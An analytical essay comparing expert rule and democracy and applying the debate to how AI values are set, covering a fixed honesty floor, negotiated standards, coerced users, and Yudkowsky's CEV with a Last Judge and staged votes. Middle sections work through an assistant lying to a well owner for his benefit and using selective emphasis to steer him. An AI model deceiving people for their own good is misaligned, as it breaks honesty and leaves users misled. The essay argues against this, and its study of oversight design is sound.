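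Caplan replied in *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that majorities give orders too. If a panel of economists blocks a tariff, it may only be stopping the majority from bossing consumers around. He added that if it is arrogant to boss people around because you know better, it is more arrogant to do so when you don't. Estlund agreed in *On Bosses* (2006) that a ruling majority is also a boss, but said that some bosses are legitimate. He denied only that "because I know best" is a good enough reason to rule others. In a further Cato Unbound post, Caplan said that Estlund's standard of acceptability came close to a circular defence of democracy.

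Brennan replies to Estlund that an epistocrat need not claim that knowledge entitles anyone to rule, only that incompetence is a reason to deny someone power. This avoids the fallacy, but if the sixty lose their votes, the forty will make every decision for the town, and the sixty can still ask why they should obey.

Thomas Mulligan objects in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason* (2015) that arguments like Estlund's would also rule out democracy and every other plausible system. He is right that no system could survive if one reasonable doubter could veto it. Equal votes still have an advantage, because people can use them without first agreeing on who is wise.

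There are also practical reasons to doubt that experts should rule. Daniel Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* (2016) that an expert's orders are useful only if people find it easier to follow them reliably than to judge the matter for themselves. He thinks that citizens of a society with many different outlooks usually have no reason to obey experts as a general policy, or have reason to obey different experts. Lippert-Rasmussen adds that experts may have worse options to choose from. Suppose residents would help to dig a new well if an elected council asked them, but not if a panel of chemists did. Even if the panel chose the best option open to it, the result could be worse than a poor choice by the council, which has better options.

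Somebody also has to write the test of who is well informed. Suppose the town's test covers pumps and pipes instead of water quality, and 20 of the 30 people who pass it want the well open. If those 30 get the extra votes, the well stays open by 80 to 50. Whoever writes the test can therefore decide the result without appearing to. Southern officials in the United States used literacy tests this way to keep Black citizens from voting.

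### A fixed floor for AI

AI developers face the same problem when they decide what counts as being informed. Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that developers hold every AI to the same fixed standards, whatever its users prefer.

Training an AI on people's ratings encourages sycophancy. Kazeev and Phan don't think consulting a more representative group would fix this. They argue that even people's settled preferences can help keep a society badly run. Where officials expect bribes, paying them may be sensible, but an assistant that helped everyone pay would strengthen the system that made bribes necessary.

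Their evidence about people's values is uneven. They cite a survey in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting jobs through personal connections was common. In another, 68% of Europeans said that bribery or connections were often the easiest way to get certain public services. These surveys measure what people think happens, not what they want. A better example is the belief, held by roughly 30% of adults worldwide, that a child needs physical punishment to grow up properly. An assistant that reflected local opinion would have to endorse hitting children in some places.

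Kazeev and Phan would instead hold every AI to minimum standards that no user or culture could lower. The AI would aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. It would refuse if it could not help within those limits. Beyond the minimum standards, it would adapt to people's languages and customs, and to their different views on questions such as how to weigh economic growth against conservation.

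An assistant that met this standard would tell all hundred residents that the chance of poison was 80%, whatever they hoped to hear. It would not tell them how much a family tradition was worth or who should decide whether to close the well.

### Why honesty must be a limit

Kazeev and Phan want researchers to judge an AI by results instead of approval, for instance by whether its medical advice makes patients healthier. This would discourage flattery, but an AI that aimed only at good results would learn to deceive people for their own good. Patients may be more likely to keep taking a medicine if they overestimate how well it works, and a runner may keep training for a marathon because she overestimates her talent.

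Suppose an assistant wants to persuade Martin to stop drinking from his well, and stopping would make him 7 units better off on average. If it tells him the truth, there is a 50% chance that he will stop. If it falsely claims that a laboratory has proved the water is poisoned, the chance is 90%. The lie raises the expected benefit from 3.5 to 6.3 units. A penalty of 2 units for lying would not prevent it, since the lie gains 2.8. A penalty of 5 would prevent this lie, but not one that gained more than 5. If honesty is instead a limit on what the assistant may do, no benefit is large enough to justify lying.

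This is also where the floor differs most from coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). A CEV machine would tell kind lies if it concluded that people would approve of such lies on reflection, but Kazeev and Phan's AI would not.

The limit still allows some persuasion. Their AI could write a persuasive sales pitch, though it could not invent a customer's testimonial. Like an honest doctor, it could also choose what to emphasise and when to say it. An assistant that knew Martin well could use this freedom to steer him. It might mention a four-in-five chance of poison instead of a one-in-five chance of safety because it predicted this would frighten him more. Kazeev and Phan's definition of dishonesty includes "strategically incomplete" answers, but it is hard to say when a choice of emphasis becomes strategic.

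### Whether the floor is an imposition

Critics can say that the floor is a set of Western values that its designers impose on everyone else. Kazeev and Phan admit that any defence they offer comes from within a tradition. They reply that we can test each part of the floor against something other than public opinion: accuracy against the facts, competence against results, honesty against the AI's own estimates, and lawfulness against how predictably officials apply the rules. They add that people need these things to achieve almost any goal, so the floor concerns means rather than ends.

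This defends accuracy well, because the chance that the well is poisoned doesn't depend on what anyone believes. It defends lawfulness less well. Kazeev and Phan note that 67 countries make same-sex activity a crime, and a government that enforced such a law without exception would be applying its rules predictably. Kazeev and Phan say an AI need not carry out every lawful request, but an AI that refused to help enforce this law would need some further moral standard.

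The floor also seems to exclude less than Kazeev and Phan want. They would let an AI adapt to either side of a disagreement if neither side breaks the floor and no outside test shows who is right, and they say views about gender roles have no such test. By that rule, an AI should often adapt to local views about what women may do, yet they want it to reject misogyny. They may be right, but rejecting misogyny in these cases requires a judgement about equality that is not among their four standards.

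An outside test doesn't answer Estlund's question either. A laboratory test can show that the sixty are wrong about the water, but not that an AI's designers are entitled to set its standards for everyone. Kazeev and Phan reply that a fair process can produce bad standards, and that majorities have often supported discrimination. They also point out that training on people's ratings is hardly democratic when it reflects whichever raters a company paid. They want developers to publish the floor, explain it and let affected communities challenge it. But they see no need for a new institution, because benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already do much of this work. That might leave nobody with a duty to answer a challenge.

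### Standards that people negotiate

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people an AI affects negotiate its standards. The standards would depend on the AI's job, so a self-driving car would follow the rules of the road and an assistant the norms for helping people. They think people are more likely to agree on such standards than on one scale for ranking every possible outcome. Their approach also doesn't depend on finding an unusually benevolent developer.

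Negotiation does not have to give everyone an equal say. For example, copyright holders might have a veto even if most users wanted an AI that could copy published stories. The people most harmed by abusive language might have more say over what counts as abusive. Unlike Mill's graduates, they would get extra influence mainly because they have more to lose, though they may also know more about the harm.

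Real negotiations among millions of people would be slow. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) defends fair agreement as a way to stop one party from imposing its views on the others, but proposes that AI systems approximate such agreement when time and computing power are short. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also let an AI follow standards that people *would* agree to. This saves time, but someone then has to predict what the sixty would accept, and they may reject the prediction.

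Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people who can't agree use separate AI systems, as long as these have little effect on anyone else. When the effects are large, they hope people will at least agree on minimum safety standards. Kazeev and Phan worry that people with bad values may negotiate bad standards. For example, officials who all take bribes might agree on an AI that helps them do it.

### When an AI's rules coerce people

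In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask whether an AI coerces people if it follows values they don't share. In their example, a personal AI assistant refuses to buy meat. If the user can easily buy it herself or use another assistant, she hasn't been coerced, just as a vegan supermarket doesn't coerce its customers. But if everyone had to shop through that assistant, the people who set its rules would be coercing her.

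Competition can therefore prevent some coercion without a vote. Experts could choose each AI's rules, as long as people could easily switch to an AI with different rules. Competition doesn't help where people must share one choice, as with the town's well or a single very powerful AI.

Steingrüber and Baum also doubt that democratic input would automatically justify the coercion that remains. The organisers must choose a voting rule before anyone can vote on it, and some people may reasonably reject their choice. The result may also be too vague to use. All hundred residents might agree that nobody should drink poisoned water, but the council still would not know whether to close the well. If officials filled in the details, they would again be imposing their own views.

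Experts might also justify overriding a vote by giving each moral view a probability and choosing the action with the highest expected value. Suppose they give a 70% chance to a view on which closing the well against the vote is worth 4 units, and a 30% chance to one on which it is a wrong worth −10. The expected value of closing it is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.2, so they should leave the well open. But at 75% it would be +0.5, so the experts' choice of probabilities could decide whether the well is closed. They would also need a way to measure both views in the same units.

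Voting may sometimes produce better answers than experts. If 101 people vote independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time when each person has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time when each has a 40% chance. Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters rarely judge independently, and that a group of experts could also become more accurate by voting.

They conclude that experts or voters alone may not be enough, and suggest combining the two and preventing AI monopolies. The town could combine them by separating the facts from the values. Residents could agree in advance to close any well with more than a 10% chance of poison, the level at which they would all rather close it, and let a laboratory that both groups trust measure the risk. Residents with unusual attachments might still object to the 10% threshold, but the sixty would be following a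 rule they had helped to make.

### The Last Judge

People living under CEV would have nowhere else to go, so it needs especially good checks. But Yudkowsky declined in 2004 to include anything like Kazeev and Phan's floor. He thought writing a bill of rights into the machine would amount to taking over the world, and that if he listed ten rights, at least three would be wrong. He hoped that whatever system humanity chose next would include such rights, but admitted that a majority might reject rights that a minority considered absolute.

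Yudkowsky suggested that the programmers might appoint a *Last Judge*, someone tolerant and broad-minded who would look at the predicted outcome before the machine took effect. The judge could only let the machine proceed or stop it. In his words, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." If the judge said no, humanity would be no worse off than before, whereas a judge who could make changes would be deciding the future for everyone.

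The judge could easily make a mistake. Yudkowsky imagines Americans from 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Many would be horrified, including some opponents of slavery who were disgusted by interracial marriage. A good future might shock us just as much, so horror alone is not a good reason to stop a future. The judge might also approve something terrible because the machine justified it persuasively.

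Programmers who can repeatedly reject what the machine produces can also steer the outcome. Suppose each new version has a 10% chance of producing a future that suits their private tastes. If they can reject versions until they find one they like, they have a 27% chance of finding it within three tries and an 81% chance within sixteen. Yudkowsky would allow about three tries.

After the machine started, people would have little chance to check it. Yudkowsky did not think CEV had any moral authority, and felt no duty to change his opinions if its conclusions differed from his. But he thought it should not argue with people or show them its reasoning, because they needed to work out their own philosophies. People would have to trust whoever had checked it beforehand.

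### Inspecting the result without rewriting it

Yudkowsky again uses the ancient Greeks to show why inspecting a CEV machine's plans is both necessary and dangerous. If the Greeks had built one and looked at its plans, they might have rewritten them because nobody died gloriously in battle. But if they had refused on principle to look, they might have missed a programming error and been turned into paperclips.

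He suggests a compromise in which one person, the judge, looks and sends out a single answer, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. If the answer is 0, the programmers learn nothing else, so they can't use what the judge saw to adjust the result. One way to guarantee this, he suggests, would be for the judge to volunteer to sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0.

That would keep the secret, but it would give the judge a strong reason to say yes. A safer version would need to isolate the judge without making a refusal fatal. The secrecy would also make errors hard to fix, because the programmers would know that something was wrong but not what. Yudkowsky adds that even looking at the predicted future could be dangerous, since it might contain things that could take over a human mind.

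### If most people are selfish

Yudkowsky also worried about what he called "selfish bastards". In the 2004 essay, he considered that only 20% of people might care about fairness, even after extrapolation. The other 80% might let anyone with a powerful computer create conscious beings and torture them, since this would not hurt the voters. His position at the time was that he would not adjust the machine to prevent this, though the programmers could still switch it off.

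In the later version, the selfish group is 90% of humanity and wants its privileges so much that even a determined minority can't outbargain it. Yudkowsky thinks the reasons for including everyone would then be weaker. For instance, being fair to the 90% would mean being unfair to the artificial people they hurt. He proposes that the people who contributed to the project vote in stages.

| Stage | What happens | How it could fail |
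|---|---|---|
| Everyone's CEV | The machine works out what all living people would want, as if nobody were going to check the answer. | It may extrapolate people badly. |
| First vote | The contributors' extrapolated volitions, weighted by how much each contributed, accept or reject the result. If they accept it, the machine runs it. | A few rich funders may have most of the influence, and may be selfish too. |
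| Fallback | The machine starts again with everyone, but leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes or welfare if it had unchecked power. | It may silence most of humanity, or misjudge how people would behave. |
| Second vote | The contributors accept or reject the fallback. | They may approve it because it suits them. |
| Shutdown | If they reject it, the machine switches itself off, and the builders reconsider or follow a plan they agreed earlier. | The builders may keep trying until they like the answer, or a rival may finish first. |

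The machine would remove any concern about the vote from its model of people, to stop them from tailoring their wishes to pass it. This could also remove a sincere objection to letting the contributors judge everyone else. The machine would also stop contributors from rejecting the first result just because they expected to prefer the fallback. They should reject it only if it is too horrible to allow, but people would disagree about what is too horrible.

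The contributors could choose between three results: everyone's CEV, the fallback and a shutdown. That gives them about as much influence as the three tries Yudkowsky allowed in 2004. It is much less than the power to design the future, but more than an off switch, because their first "no" leads to the fallback, which reflects fewer people's wishes.

Yudkowsky defends the fallback as a kind of poetic justice. People who think it is acceptable to act without regard for others can't complain when the project excludes them without asking. This argument works against someone who defends selfish power, but not against someone who knows he would abuse power and therefore wants limits on everyone. He can consistently object to contributors who exclude him. The proposal also doesn't put the voting contributors through the same filter.

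The most serious weakness is that both votes rely on the same extrapolation method as the result they are meant to check. If an error in the extrapolation makes everyone more callous, it will probably make the extrapolated contributors more callous too, and they may approve a future that would horrify the real ones. The staged vote is therefore a poor substitute for a human Last Judge, who would not share that error. But using both the vote and a Last Judge would bring back the temptation to meddle.

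### Questions for an outside reviewer

Thomas Cederborg's objection to the random dictator shows how much an outside critic can contribute. In accepting it, Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who could not reliably see the problem, potentially including himself, was not reliably smart enough to build CEV. A reviewer can put these questions to any project that claims to act for everyone:

1. **Who decides that someone is mistaken, and who can remove them?** Ask for names and procedures. "The evidence decides" is not an answer, because somebody chooses and interprets the evidence.
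2. **Which decisions depend on facts, and which on values?** Experts may be well placed to estimate the risk from a well, but the people who drink from it should help to decide how much risk is acceptable.
3. **Can people who disagree go elsewhere, and what would it cost them?** If they have no real alternative, the project needs a stronger justification than a company with many competitors.
4. **Has the project consulted people, or predicted what they would say?** If it relies on predictions, ask how often it has compared them with real answers, such as those from deliberative polls, and what it does when people reject them.
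5. **May the project deceive people for their own good?** Ask about selective emphasis as well as outright lies, and ask to see what different groups of people have heard.
6. **When did the project last correct its own leaders?** If it finds mistakes only in other people's values, it may be treating disagreement as error.
7. **Who can stop the project, and what would happen to them if they did?** A judge who would lose her job or her life is not independent.
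8. **How many results has the project rejected, and why?** Ask for a record of every attempt, including any changes to the method after someone saw the outcome.
9. **Would the builders pass the tests they use to exclude others?** Ask someone they did not choose to apply the tests to them.
10. **What happens after a "no"?** Find out whether the project would really stop, or would try again with fewer people in the room.
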